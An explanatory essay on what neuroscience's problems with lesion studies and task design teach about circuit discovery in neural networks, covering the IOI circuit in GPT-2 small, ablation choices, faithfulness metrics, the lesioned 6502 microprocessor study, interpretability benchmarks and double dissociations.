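# What neuroscience's problems with lesions and tasks teach about circuits in neural networks

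## Brain lesions, network ablations and the role of the task

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of AI research that tries to explain what a trained neural network does in terms of its internal parts. Much of the work goes into finding circuits, which are subsets of a network's parts and connections that researchers think carry out some task, such as completing a sentence with the right name. To find a circuit, researchers switch parts off or swap their values and see how the output changes.

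Neuroscientists have worked in a similar way for more than 150 years. They damage a part of an animal's brain, or study a patient in whom a stroke has done the damage, and infer what the part does from what goes wrong. They have found that these inferences can be wrong, sometimes because of the damage itself and sometimes because of the task they gave the subject. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues, 2024) includes the use of neuroscience methods on opaque AI systems among its proposals for making AI safer. Researchers who use these methods on AI systems may repeat some of the same mistakes.

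### From a deficit to a function

In the classic case, from 1861, Paul Broca examined a patient in Paris who seemed to understand speech but could say almost nothing except the syllable "tan". After the man died, Broca found damage in the left frontal lobe and concluded that this region serves speech production.

Researchers lesion a part of a system, by damaging or silencing it, to learn what it does. If the subject performs a task with the part intact but fails without it, they conclude that the part contributes to the task. A careful experiment can make that conclusion quite secure, but it doesn't show that the part's function is to do the task. The British psychologist Richard Gregory pointed out that removing a resistor from a radio may make it howl, but this doesn't mean the resistor's function is to suppress howling.

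That last step is valid only if the damage stays inside the part, the rest of the brain keeps working as before, and the task tests the ability it is named after. The surgery cannot guarantee the third condition.

In a neural network, the same operation is called ablation. A researcher replaces a part's activation (the numbers it outputs on a given input) with some other value and reruns the network. This can be done far more precisely in a network than in a brain. In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) liken interpretability to the cognitive scientist's problem of understanding the mind, but point out that researchers can measure and manipulate a network's variables with perfect precision. An ablation hits exactly the part the researcher targets, and the researcher can undo it and repeat it on the same network as often as needed. The premise about stray damage therefore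 holds almost automatically, but the other two premises still need support.

### A transformer as a graph

Nearly all large language models are transformers. They take in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keep a long list of numbers, called the residual stream, at each token's position. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, describe the stream as a shared channel that each part of the network reads from and adds its results to.

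The parts, or components, are usually attention heads or MLP (multilayer perceptron) blocks. An attention head moves information from earlier tokens to later ones, and it "attends" to a token when it gives that token a large weight in what it moves. An MLP block transforms the numbers at each position separately. Because the outputs add up in the stream, what one component writes can reach every later component. Researchers can therefore draw the whole network as a graph, with components as nodes and the possible routes between them as edges.

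GPT-2 small has 12 layers, each with 12 attention heads and one MLP block, for a total of 156 components. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) gives the number of edges as 32,491. In these terms, a circuit is a small subgraph of the model.

### The IOI circuit, step by step

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), which studies indirect object identification (IOI) in GPT-2 small, is the historical template for circuit discovery. The network is tiny by current standards, but much later work on circuits builds on this study or tests its own methods on the same task.

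In the task Wang and colleagues used, the network should continue "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". They wrote 15 sentence templates and filled their slots with random names, places and objects.

**Choose a score.** Before it produces probabilities, a language model assigns each possible next token a raw number, the logit. The logit difference here is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". Over 100,000 prompts it averaged 3.56, and the right name beat the wrong one 99.3% of the time. (A difference of 3.56 means odds of about 35 to 1 between the two names.)

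The contrast pairs each clean prompt, which elicits the behavior, with a corrupted prompt that uses the same template but three unrelated names, such as "When Gary and Nora went to the store, Naomi gave a drink to". The corrupted prompt is still grammatical, but no name occurs twice, so there is no single right answer.

In activation patching, the researcher runs the network on the clean and corrupted prompts and stores all activations. The researcher then reruns the clean prompt, replacing one head's output with its value from the corrupted prompt. If the logit difference collapses, the head was carrying something needed for the task. This replacement also changes everything downstream of the head, so Wang and colleagues devised path patching to find which heads act on the output directly. Path patching changes a head's contribution only along chosen routes and holds the other heads at their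 clean values.

The tracing ran backwards from the final layers, where only a few heads had a large direct effect. Patching three of them cut the logit difference sharply. These heads attended mostly to the indirect object, and a check on their weights showed that they would copy a name they attended to in over 95% of cases, against less than 20% for an average head. They are therefore called "Name Mover Heads". Path patching into the Name Movers revealed four "S-Inhibition Heads" (S for subject), which steer the Name Movers' attention away from the repeated name, John, and so towards Mary. Another step back led to heads that detect the repetition.

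The finished circuit has 26 heads in seven classes. Together, they amount to a simple algorithm: find the names, drop the one that occurs twice, and output the one that is left. Some of the classes fit this algorithm less well. Negative Name Mover Heads make the right answer less likely, and Backup Name Mover Heads take over only when a researcher has removed the regular Name Mover Heads.

With all other heads ablated, the 26 heads in the explanation kept 87% of the logit difference. The explanation also correctly predicted a failure. If the network finds the answer by detecting a repeated name, then repeating Mary as well should cause errors. When Mary was repeated, the wrong name scored higher than the right one 23% of the time, up from 0.7%.

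Other checks went less well. If the circuit contains everything that matters, removing some of its heads should hurt the circuit and the full network equally. Wang and colleagues searched for exceptions and found sets of heads whose removal left the two scores as much as 3.09 apart, which is most of the original 3.56. A cruder circuit, without the Backup and Negative heads, also came closer to the full network's score than the complete circuit did (a gap of 0.1 against 0.46), so more than one circuit can score well. The study never ablated the MLP blocks when it tested the heads, so it showed only that the 26 heads do the task with every MLP block still running.

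### Three kinds of ablation

Ablating part of a neural network, unlike surgically removing brain tissue, requires choosing a value to replace the missing activation, and this choice matters more than one might expect.

Zero ablation replaces a component's output with zeros. It is the closest thing to cutting the component out, but zero is an arbitrary value. Later components may rely on the usual output as a kind of constant, and without it the network can end up in a state it never reaches on real text. Wang and colleagues found that zero ablation gave noisy results.

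Mean ablation replaces a part's activation with its average over some set of prompts. For IOI, the set was the prompts with three different names, because every ordinary IOI prompt repeats a name. An average over ordinary prompts would still carry the information that a name is repeated, so the ablation would leave the network a large part of the answer.

Resample ablation puts in the part's value on another input, usually the corrupted partner. It is activation patching under another name.

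Mean and resample ablation keep the network closer to its normal range. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) explains that these methods delete only the information that varies across the prompts and preserve what stays constant. If every prompt is a grammatical English sentence, a head that handles only general grammar will look irrelevant. Researchers often want this, but the paper concludes that the task a circuit has to perform therefore depends in part on the ablation used to test it.

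### Necessity, sufficiency and faithfulness

A part is necessary for a task if removing it impairs performance. It is sufficient if it can support the task with everything else ablated. Lesion studies test necessity. Sufficiency is much harder to test in a brain, because nobody can remove everything except one region and still test the subject.

Removing any large chunk of a network does some harm, so a drop in performance alone proves little. Li and Subramani correct for this by also ablating a random set of components outside the circuit, with the same size and mix of heads and MLP blocks as the circuit. They define necessity as the accuracy after the random ablation minus the accuracy after the circuit ablation, divided by the accuracy of the intact network. If the intact network gets 90% right, the random ablation leaves 65% and the circuit ablation leaves 20%, necessity is (65 − 20)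 / 90 = 0.5.

A circuit can be sufficient for a task without being necessary. Wang and colleagues imagine a network with two identical circuits, neither of which is necessary because either can perform the whole task alone. The MLP blocks of GPT-2 small behave a bit like this on IOI. Removing any single block after the first does little damage, while removing all of them makes the task impossible.

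Faithfulness puts a number on sufficiency. It is the share of the full network's performance that the circuit keeps when a researcher ablates everything outside it. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, use this formula:

f = (m(C) − m(empty)) / (m(G) − m(empty))

Here m is the score, typically the logit difference, C is the circuit, G is the full network, and "empty" is the network with all components ablated. Suppose the full network scores 3.5, the circuit alone 2.9 and the fully ablated network 0.5. Then f = (2.9 − 0.5) / (3.5 − 0.5) = 2.4 / 3.0 = 0.8, so the circuit recovers 80% of the difference in score between the fully ablated network and the full one.

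The value of f in that formula depends on the empty circuit's score. If the empty circuit had scored −1.5, as it might if the corrupted prompts made John the right answer, the same scores of 2.9 and 3.5 would give 4.4 / 5.0 = 0.88. The 87% figure for the original IOI circuit compares the circuit's score directly with the full network's, so it would equal f only if the empty circuit scored exactly zero. *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (Rai, Geva and Yao, 2026) points out that f can also fall outside the range from 0 to 1. A circuit that leaves out the heads that push against the right answer can beat the full network, which puts f above 1, and a circuit that does worse than the empty circuit has a negative f.

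### Scoring every edge at once

Tracing a circuit by hand was laborious, and patching 32,491 edges one at a time is slow even for a small network. Attribution methods instead estimate the effect of patching each edge. Edge attribution patching (EAP) multiplies the difference between an edge's corrupted and clean values by the slope of the score at the clean value. It needs only two forward runs and one backward run (the computation that yields slopes during training) to score every edge.

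The estimate goes wrong where the slope is flat at the clean value but the score changes further along. Hanna and colleagues therefore average the slope over several points between the corrupted and the clean input. Their method, EAP-IG (IG for "integrated gradients"), works with as few as five points, and it found circuits at least as faithful as EAP's on the six tasks they tried. Mueller and colleagues found that attribution methods and methods that learn which parts to mask were the best at locating circuits. Researchers still compare new methods with the EAP family. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) do so in *Beyond Patching* for a method that needs no corrupted prompts. They wanted to avoid using pairs of clean and corrupted prompts because the pairs tie the discovered circuit to choices in prompt design.

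Circuits take so little compute to find that researchers can compare many of them. They do this with the Jaccard index, which is the number of parts two circuits share divided by the number of parts that occur in at least one of them. Identical circuits score 1 and disjoint ones 0. Two circuits of 20 heads with 10 heads in common score 10 / 30, or 0.33, even though half of each circuit's heads are shared. Larger circuits also overlap more by chance. Two random selections of a tenth of a network's parts will score about 0.05, and two random halves about 0.33.

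Li and Subramani ran EAP-IG and another attribution method on the same networks and tasks. The two methods' circuits for the same task had a Jaccard index of only 0.23, with heads and MLP blocks as the units. This low overlap doesn't show which circuit is wrong, or whether either is. Hanna and colleagues found that circuits can overlap heavily with a reference circuit and still fail to reproduce the network's behavior, so a high index wouldn't have shown that the circuits were good.

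### What it means for a mechanism to depend on the task

A system's behavior is everything it does, tested or not, while a task is what an experimenter asks it to do. Circuit researchers tend to name tasks with everyday words like "addition", but Rai and colleagues note that in practice these researchers work with a dataset of examples that stands in for the concept. Mueller and colleagues add that the corrupted input largely defines the task, and the score also helps define it.

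Task-relativity is the dependence of a claimed mechanism on the task used to find it. A circuit claim is a claim that certain components of a network carry out a task T, each with a certain function. T is defined by a set of prompts, a corrupted version of each, and a score. The claim is task-relative to the extent that the components or their assigned functions change when T changes and the network stays the same.

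A circuit's dependence on the task is harmless in one sense. Carl Craver and other philosophers of mechanism hold that every mechanism is a mechanism *of* some phenomenon, and that what counts as a part depends on the phenomenon. A heart pumps blood and also makes a thumping sound, and the parts that explain the pumping differ from those that explain the sound. Cardiologists don't see this as a problem. In the same way, nobody should expect the circuit for IOI to match the circuit for addition.

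The troubling sense concerns the function of a single part. If a researcher finds that a head "moves names" on one task, but on another task the same head does something the label doesn't fit, then the label described the experiment at least as much as the head.

The IOI study contains a mild case of this. Earlier work had identified induction heads, which complete repeated patterns by raising the probability of "B" after "A B … A". Two such heads sit in the IOI circuit, where their output instead signals to later heads that a name has occurred before, and where. Wang and colleagues note the difference. The heads may perform the same operation in both cases, looking up what followed an earlier occurrence, with only the use of the result differing. Consistent with this, the two heads did complete patterns when the researchers fed the network repeated sequences of random tokens. But that test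 went outside the IOI task, and researchers who stay within a single dataset cannot tell whether a head's function is stable or their label for it fits only that dataset.

Lesion studies can go wrong in the step from damage to function. A part may matter to every task and so explain none in particular, or other parts may take over once it is gone. Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording showed how badly this step can go, even with perfect access to the system, when they lesioned a simulated microprocessor running three video games. Task design can cause errors before anyone touches a component, and more precise ablations don't fix them. A poorly chosen contrast can remove the wrong thing, researchers may treat one sentence pattern as a test of a whole ability, and a very simple task can make a complicated system look simple, which is one reason some neuroscientists have called for studying behavior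 first.

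## A microprocessor lesioned while it ran three video games

Neuroscientists can't check the function they assign to a brain area against a known correct answer. That check is possible for a machine, because its designers know how it works. Two well-known critiques of biological methods therefore apply those methods to machines, one in a thought experiment and the other in a simulation.

In *Can a biologist fix a radio?* (2002), Yuri Lazebnik, who studied cell death, imagines biologists trying to repair an old transistor radio with about a hundred parts. They buy many identical radios and sort the parts by shape and color. Then they remove parts one at a time, or shoot the radios at close range with metal particles, and record the faults that follow. One researcher finds a wire whose removal stops the music. The wire leads to a long, extendable metal object, which the field names the Most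 Important Component. A graduate student elsewhere then finds a graphite object that the radio needs, and shows that the radio can play without the metal one. The two camps argue until someone discovers a switch that determines which object the radio needs.

Lazebnik doesn't identify the objects, but they are presumably two antennas for different wavebands. If so, both camps did their lesions properly, but each had its radios set to one band and wrongly concluded that the part required for that band was required for radio reception in general.

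Lazebnik himself drew a different lesson, that biologists lack the exact, quantitative language engineers use to describe circuits. His experiment of shooting a radio was hypothetical, but fifteen years later Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, ran a similar experiment on a chip.

### The chip and its behaviors

"Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?" examines the MOS 6502, the processor used in the Apple I, the Commodore 64 and, in a nearly identical version, the Atari VCS game console. An earlier project, Visual6502, had removed the casing from several of these chips with hot sulfuric acid, photographed the silicon under a microscope and traced the wiring between 3,510 transistors, which are electrical switches. With that map, a computer can simulate the state of every transistor and the voltage on every wire accurately enough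 to run the original games.

Jonas and Kording treated the game system as an animal and three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as its "behaviors". Each game started up and ran for ten simulated seconds without a player, because the simulator was too slow to play on and had no joystick.

Computer engineering students know what a good explanation of this chip looks like. The processor reads an instruction from memory, decodes it, and changes its own state or sends something out. If the instruction is to add the contents of two registers (stores that hold one byte each), the arithmetic unit does the sum. This unit contains adders made of logic gates, and each gate consists of a few transistors. Jonas and Kording wanted to see whether the standard methods of neuroscience would lead towards this description.

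In "Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?", Jonas and Kording lesioned every transistor on the chip, one at a time, by forcing its input high, which left it permanently on. After each lesion, they checked whether the system could still draw the first frame of each game.

| Effect of the lesion | Transistors | Share |
|---|---|---|
| No game stopped | 1,565 | 45% |
| All three games stopped | 1,560 | 44% |
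| Two games stopped | 200 | 6% |
| One game stopped | 186 | 5% |

(The published counts add up to 3,511, one more than the number of transistors.)

Each of the 186 transistors in the last row is necessary for exactly one game, a result that would be attractive in a brain. Jonas and Kording jokingly suggest that there may be a Donkey Kong transistor, but they call the finding "grossly misleading" because the transistors implement simple functions such as addition and have no special connection to any game.

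The other rows don't help much either. A lesion in the first row left the opening frame intact, so the test counted it as harmless even if it garbled the game a second later. A transistor whose removal stops every game could belong to the clock, the instruction decoder or anything else that all programs rely on.

### Why there is no Donkey Kong transistor

The games share one processor, and its designers didn't reserve any transistors for a particular game. The games may well need the same basic operations, but they apply them to different numbers and in a different order. A fault in a shared part therefore shows up only in a program that uses the part in the way the fault affects.

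A circuit that adds two-digit binary numbers is small enough to show this in full. Write the first number as a₁a₀ and the second as b₁b₀, so that 1 is 01, 2 is 10 and 3 is 11. The circuit works from right to left, as people do on paper:

- The right digit of the sum is 1 if exactly one of a₀ and b₀ is 1.
- The carry is 1 if both a₀ and b₀ are 1.
- The middle digit is 1 if an odd number of a₁, b₁ and the carry are 1.
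- The left digit is 1 if at least two of a₁, b₁ and the carry are 1.

For 1 + 2, or 01 + 10 in binary, the right digit is 1, the carry is 0 and the middle digit is 1, so the result is 011, which is 3. For 1 + 1, or 01 + 01, the right digit is 0 and the carry is 1. The carry makes the middle digit 1, so the result is 010, which is 2.

If a lesion holds the carry at 0, 1 + 2 still gives 3 because it needs no carry, but 1 + 1 gives 0. Someone who tests only these two sums will find that the lesioned gate is necessary for 1 + 1 but not for 1 + 2, and may well call it the one-plus-one gate.

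It gets worse if the lesion holds the carry at 1 instead.

| Sum | Intact | Carry held at 0 | Carry held at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 + 2 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| 1 + 1 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 2 + 2 | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| 3 + 3 | 6 | 4 | 6 |

Now 1 + 1 comes out right and 1 + 2 comes out wrong, so the same gate looks specific to the other sum. Jonas and Kording only forced transistors on. If they had forced them off, some of the 186 might have looked "specific" to a different game, or to none. Circuit researchers face a similar problem when they choose between zero, mean and resample ablation.

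### What the other methods found

Jonas and Kording also tried most of the other tools that a neuroscientist might use on a brain.

They first took the part of the chip that holds three of the registers and ran an algorithm that groups transistors by their connections. It sorted the transistors into several types. Some store a value in step with the clock, and others mostly turn a 1 into a 0 or a 0 into a 1. These groups reflect real differences in how the transistors are used, but the chip has only one physical type of transistor, and a list of groups falls far short of explaining what the processor does with its registers.

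Jonas and Kording next plotted tuning curves, which show how strongly a nerve cell responds to different values of a stimulus. They counted each time a transistor switched from off to on as a nerve impulse and plotted the rate against the brightness of the latest pixel on the screen. A few transistors were strongly tuned to brightness. However, they knew from the chip's design that the five examples they displayed have no direct role in setting a pixel's brightness. The tuning probably came from differences between stages of the game.

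The same thing can happen in an artificial network. The Transmitter's *Can an emerging field called 'neural systems understanding' explain the brain?* describes work by the computational neuroscientist Grace Lindsay and her team on a network trained to recognize images. The team traced the flow of information through the network and found that some units had nothing to do with its overall ability to identify things, even though they fired only when certain objects were present and so looked like detectors for those objects.

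Correlations between transistors were no more helpful. Most pairs in a sample of 64 transistors hardly correlated, yet a model that treated the transistors as independent failed badly at predicting how many would switch at once. Neuroscientists have found the same pattern in real neurons and often hope it will reveal how neurons interact, but the chip produces it with very simple interactions. Averaging activity over regions of the chip gave rhythms that look a lot like brain waves, but these were by-products of the computation.

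Another analysis tested whether past activity in one region helps to predict later activity in another. It correctly found that the registers affect the accumulator, where the results of arithmetic collect. But it missed the influence in the opposite direction while Pitfall ran, and during Donkey Kong it falsely detected communication between two parts of the decoder that work independently. The analysis therefore inferred different wiring for different games on the same chip.

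Finally, they compressed the activity of all 3,510 transistors into six patterns over time. They chose six by hand because that number gave the most interpretable results. One pattern followed the chip's clock, and another followed the signal that switches between reading and writing memory. Both are real signals that an engineer would recognize, but someone who didn't already know how the chip works would learn little from them about how it processes information. Jonas and Kording add that they recorded the games only as they started up, so the recordings missed many aspects of the chip's computation.

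### How well the chip stands in for a brain or a network

An obvious objection is that the games are software. Donkey Kong is stored in a cartridge, so damaging the processor could not have uncovered a part specific to Donkey Kong. A general-purpose machine is a very poor place to look for task-specific hardware, and brains may well have more of it. Jonas and Kording concede that a large mammal's brain is far more specialized than their chip.

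The objection is stronger for artificial networks. In *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*, the interpretability researcher Chris Olah compares a network's parameters, the numbers it learns in training, to a compiled program, and its architecture to the machine that runs the program. He calls this "quite a deep analogy". On that view, ablating an attention head is more like deleting lines of a game's code than breaking a transistor, and code can be specific to one game.

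But programs also contain subroutines that many functions call. The induction heads in the IOI circuit look a bit like one, since they also complete patterns outside that task. If a researcher deletes a subroutine and tests two functions, only one of which needs it for the test inputs, the result will be as misleading as it was for the carry gate. So the software objection shows that networks can have task-specific parts, but researchers can still mistake a shared part for a specific one.

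Brains are also redundant, noisy and evolved, whereas a small team designed the 6502 in a few years. In *Can we reverse engineer the brain like a computer?*, Benster points out that a damaged processor tends either to run or to crash, while brain lesions more often change behavior subtly. He describes an experiment in which researchers used a laser to destroy small groups of neurons that were active when larval zebrafish swam. The effects varied widely, and after one lesion in an area thought to be important for swimming, the fish swam more often.

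In this respect, language models are closer to fish than to the chip, because ablating one head usually shifts a score and rarely breaks the whole model. A graded score picks up partial contributions that the first-frame test would miss. But when parts are redundant, a lesion can fail to reveal one that matters, because others make up for its loss.

Lazebnik's general answer to such objections is that an approach that works badly on a simple system is unlikely to work better on a complex one. This is plausible, but a method can fail on a simple system because that system lacks a property the method relies on. Division into task-specific parts might be such a property.

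Jonas and Kording themselves raise the most damaging objection to the lesion result, which is that each game engages many of the processor's functions at once. They write that the lesions might have been more meaningful if they could have made the processor repeat a single mathematical operation. They left such custom code to future work and noted that nobody can do the equivalent with an animal.

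The adder bears them out. With the carry held at 0, a lesioner who tests all 16 possible sums finds that four of them fail: 1 + 1, 1 + 3, 3 + 1 and 3 + 3. These are exactly the sums of two odd numbers, and every one of them comes out two too low. That is very nearly a description of what the carry does. There was nothing wrong with the lesion, and the mistake came from testing it on two sums. The chip study is therefore weaker evidence against lesions than it first appears, and better evidence about the choice of tasks. (John Krakauer and colleagues have used it in their case for studying behavior first.)

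Someone lesioning the processor has to notice that "sums of two odd numbers" is a meaningful group, which is much easier if they already know about binary addition. Jonas and Kording say they could have searched for adders if they had known the processor had them. Circuit researchers have a big advantage over neuroscientists, who can run only a limited number of trials before an animal tires, because they can write as many prompts as they like. But circuit researchers don't have a list of the operations a language model uses, and without one they can't be sure that a simple-looking prompt isolates a single operation.

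### How far complete access goes

*Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (Olah, 2021) makes perhaps the best-known case that networks are easier to study than brains. Researchers can record every neuron in a network on millions of inputs, without noise, and they know both the wiring and the strength of each connection. Some networks reuse the same weights in many places, which leaves far fewer distinct neurons to study. Olah puts the early visual layers of one image network at about 1,000 neurons, compared with roughly 150 million in the human primary visual cortex. Researchers can also build an input from scratch to find out what makes a neuron fire, and they can ablate or rewrite any part of the network. Everyone can work on the same network, whereas each animal has its own neurons and eventually dies.

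Jonas and Kording had most of these advantages. They could record every transistor and break any of them, and they knew all the connections and exactly how each transistor responds to its inputs. They still could not derive the textbook description of the processor from their data.

This doesn't refute Olah, who argues that access makes the work easier, not that it is enough. His favored techniques also differ from the ones in the chip study. He thinks researchers can read algorithms directly off a network's weights, and he cites a group that rebuilt a large chunk of a network from scratch and spliced it into a model. Jonas and Kording mention a similar standard, that people understand a brain region when they can replace it with a synthetic part, but they didn't try this on the chip. It would have been a useful check, because someone who mistook the carry gate for a one-plus-one gate, and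 built a substitute that carries only for 1 + 1, would find the mistake as soon as the machine had to add 3 and 3.

Benster suggests another experiment that the chip study left out. Researchers could set the inputs of a few transistors directly and read the outputs, which would reveal the logic gates, and then do the same for larger groups until they reached whole modules. Activation patching gives circuit researchers similar control. But nobody knows in advance where one module ends and the next begins, a problem that Benster raises for brains and that also applies to networks.

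Lindsay (2022), in *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks*, notes that neuroscientists often explain away a puzzling result by pointing to a region they didn't record or a change in the animal's state. With an artificial network they have complete access, so they can't do that and have to consider that their analysis may be at fault. Ba (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability*, writes that even after a decade of major advances in recording brains, a theory that links neural computation to intelligent behavior "remains elusive".

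### Testing methods on networks with known circuits

Jonas and Kording proposed that neuroscientists test their methods on systems they already understand, such as the processor, before trusting them on a brain. On his project page, *The Neurophysiology of Classical Computation*, Jonas explains that scientists can't tell whether an algorithm is useful without the data, or whether the data are useful without testing the algorithm. Starting with a system they understand would get them around this problem.

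Lindsay agrees that methods need to be tested but would test them on artificial networks, which have more in common with brains than a processor does. She also objects to using a system that researchers already understand. If they know that the chip contains adders, she argues, that knowledge may guide them to the adders, and the method will get the credit. She would rather use a trained network that nobody understands. The researcher would apply a method, use the result to predict the effect of a new intervention, and then try the intervention. A method does best if its prediction is clear and correct. Lindsay and David Bau argued for such tests again in 2023, in *Testing Methods of Neural Systems Understanding*.

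Her standard guards well against explanations that merely sound right, but it helps less with task-relativity, because the prediction may cover only the original task. For example, the claim "this gate is for 1 + 1" correctly predicts what happens to 1 + 1 and 1 + 2 every time.

Many tests of circuit discovery have used networks whose circuits are already known. Tracr, for example, compiles programs written in a small language called RASP into transformer weights, so whoever wrote the program knows what each head does. However, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) show in *InterpBench* that these compiled networks are very different from trained ones. Most of their weights and activations are zero, and they lack superposition, in which a network packs many features into the same few dimensions. A discovery method that works on a compiled network might therefore fail on a trained one.

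Gupta and colleagues therefore use the compiled network as a blueprint and train a second, more natural network to match it. They first assign each part of the blueprint to a part of the new network. During training, they replace a part's activation with the one it has on another input, make the same swap in the blueprint, and penalize the new network whenever the two outputs differ. An earlier version of the method used only this penalty, and its networks passed the swap tests while parts outside the intended circuit still influenced the answer. Gupta and colleagues also swap the activations of parts that have no counterpart in the blueprint, and penalize any departure from the correct answer.

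The result is 86 small transformers, 85 based on Tracr programs and one on a simplified version of the IOI circuit. Their weights look much more like those of ordinary trained networks than the Tracr networks' weights do. The researchers also checked how accuracy changes when they ablate the parts that a discovery method rejects. In 11 randomly chosen cases, the new networks behaved more like ordinary ones than the Tracr networks did.

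They then compared five discovery settings on 16 of the networks. ACDC, which goes through the edges and discards those whose removal makes little difference, clearly beat a method that learns a mask over whole components (p ≈ 0.0004). Earlier comparisons, which lacked a known answer, had not settled which of the two was better. EAP-IG was competitive with ACDC, while plain EAP did poorly. Jonas and Kording hoped for this kind of result, because a known problem with plain EAP showed up as wrong answers and nobody had to judge whether a circuit looked sensible.

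Mueller and colleagues include one such network in MIB, with a known IOI circuit. A method ranks the network's edges by importance, and its score is the probability that it ranks a random edge from the true circuit above a random edge from outside it. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

The benchmark's other four models, from GPT-2 small to an 8-billion-parameter Llama, have no known circuits, so the benchmark relies on faithfulness for them. It measures faithfulness at ten circuit sizes, from 0.1% of the edges to all of them, and computes two areas from the resulting curve. The area under the curve is larger for circuits that do the task well. The area between the curve and perfect agreement with the full model should be small, and it shrinks as a circuit behaves more like the model, including its flaws. A circuit that drops heads like IOI's Negative Name Movers may score better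 on the first measure and worse on the second.

MIB has a separate track for methods that look for a particular variable inside the network's activations. On that track, the features from sparse autoencoders, a popular tool that splits activations into many rarely active pieces, did no better than the network's raw neurons. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that in a later competition on the benchmark, combining several methods and filtering out components with unstable contributions both worked well for finding circuits. This may be because a single run of a single method tends to pick up components that don't belong to the circuit.

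These faithfulness scores are useful for ranking methods, but they can't confirm that a circuit is correct, since a circuit can give the right outputs without being the mechanism the model uses. In *System Identification of Neural Systems*, Han, Poggio and Cheung (2023) found that scores comparing how similarly two systems respond also have limits as a way to identify a system's architecture.

### Whether a one-task network can test task-relativity

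Even tests where the correct circuit is known don't catch the Donkey Kong mistake. Each InterpBench network performs a single task, so its heads can't have a second use, and a method that assumes every head it finds is specific to the task will never be wrong. The same method might mislabel every shared head in a larger network and still get a perfect score on InterpBench.

The answer key also defines "the true circuit" only relative to the task's own inputs. Gupta and colleagues point out that their second penalty makes the parts outside the circuit constant on those inputs, but not necessarily on others.

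A one-task network could still test part of the problem. Researchers could compile the two-digit adder into a transformer and run a discovery method first on sums that need no carry, then on all 16 sums. The first run should return a circuit without the carry, which would be correct for those prompts but wrong as a description of how the network adds. They could also vary the corrupted prompts and the score. Because they would know the program, they could work out which versions of the task make a method return the wrong circuit, and how wrong it is.

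To test for shared parts, researchers would need a network that performs at least two tasks with a known overlap, such as addition and subtraction that both rely on the same carry. The InterpBench training method doesn't seem to rule this out, but none of its 86 networks combines tasks this way. MIB runs four tasks on the same language models, but it scores each circuit only on its own task. The 6502 is still the better test system for this purpose because it runs many programs on the same parts and engineers know what those parts do. In an ordinary language model, researchers can ablate the circuit for one task and see what happens to another, but they have no known correct answer to check the result against.

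## Double dissociations and whether a part serves only one task

Neuropsychologists, who study the mind through the effects of brain damage, often test whether a lesion that impairs one task spares another. They most value double dissociations, in which one lesion impairs task A but not task B, and another impairs B but not A. From this they have usually inferred that the two tasks depend on separate mechanisms.

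### Two patients and five premises

The textbook example of a double dissociation comes from memory research. In 1953, a surgeon treated Henry Molaison (H.M.) for epilepsy by removing tissue from both temporal lobes. Afterwards H.M. could still repeat a short string of digits, but he formed almost no lasting new memories. K.F., a patient with damage to the left side of his brain, had the opposite problem. He could reliably repeat only one or two digits, yet he learned lists of words about as well as healthy people. Psychologists concluded that short-term and long-term memory are separate systems.

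H.M.'s case alone couldn't have supported that conclusion. *Double Dissociations Emerge in a Flat Attractor Network* (Malharin, Mancini and Magnuson, 2024) gives the example of someone with a damaged knee who can walk but not run. Walking uses the knee too, but running demands more of it. In the same way, a single damaged memory system might cope with a few digits and fail at anything longer. K.F.'s case makes this explanation unlikely, because he failed at the supposedly easier task and managed the harder one.

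Spelled out, the argument needs five premises:

1. The first patient does worse than the second on task A, but better than the second on task B.
2. If one system did both tasks, the patient with less of it left would not do better on either.
3. A lesion only takes something away, and the rest keeps working as before.
4. Both brains had the same organization before the damage.
5. Each task measures the ability in its name.

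The first premise compares two patients on the same task, which is easy to overlook. Suppose one system does both tasks. A patient with 70% of it left scores 90 on A and 60 on B, and a patient with 30% left scores 20 on A and 40 on B. The second patient is worse at both tasks, as one would expect after losing more of the system. The pair can still look like a double dissociation, because the first patient scores lower on B than on A and the second scores lower on A than on B.

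The two-digit adder from the microprocessor discussion violates the third premise. Holding its carry at 0 spoiled 1 + 1 but not 1 + 2, and holding it at 1 did the reverse. That is a perfect double dissociation, and both lesions hit the same wire. The second lesion doesn't remove the carry signal, it supplies a false one. (Two transistors that each stopped a different game on the 6502 would pass as a double dissociation too.)

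An ablation in a neural network can introduce a false signal in the same way, so circuit researchers can't assume the third premise. They can satisfy the fourth by applying the two lesions to separate copies of the same network.

### A double dissociation in a network without modules

People with deep dyslexia, a reading disorder that follows brain damage, make errors of meaning when they read aloud, such as reading "river" as "ocean" (Plaut and Shallice, 1993, *Deep Dyslexia*). They usually read concrete words better than abstract ones. But one patient, CAV, read 55% of abstract words correctly and did worse on concrete words. A neuropsychologist could easily infer that the brain handles the two kinds of word in separate modules.

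Plaut and Shallice built a network that pronounces a word by way of its meaning. Letter units feed a hidden layer, which feeds a layer of semantic features. "Clean-up" units exchange signals with the semantic layer and pull a rough meaning towards the nearest one the network has learned. The network has no separate modules for concrete and abstract words. The only built-in difference is that abstract words have fewer semantic features. *Effects of Word Abstractness in a Connectionist Model of Deep Dyslexia* describes this choice for an earlier version of the network.

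Plaut (1995), in *Double dissociation without modularity*, examined the effects of randomly removing some of the connections. Damage between the letters and the hidden layer mostly hurt performance on abstract words, while damage to the clean-up connections mostly hurt performance on concrete words. This is plausibly because concrete words have more features and so get more help from the clean-up units, which makes them less vulnerable to garbled input but more vulnerable when the clean-up fails.

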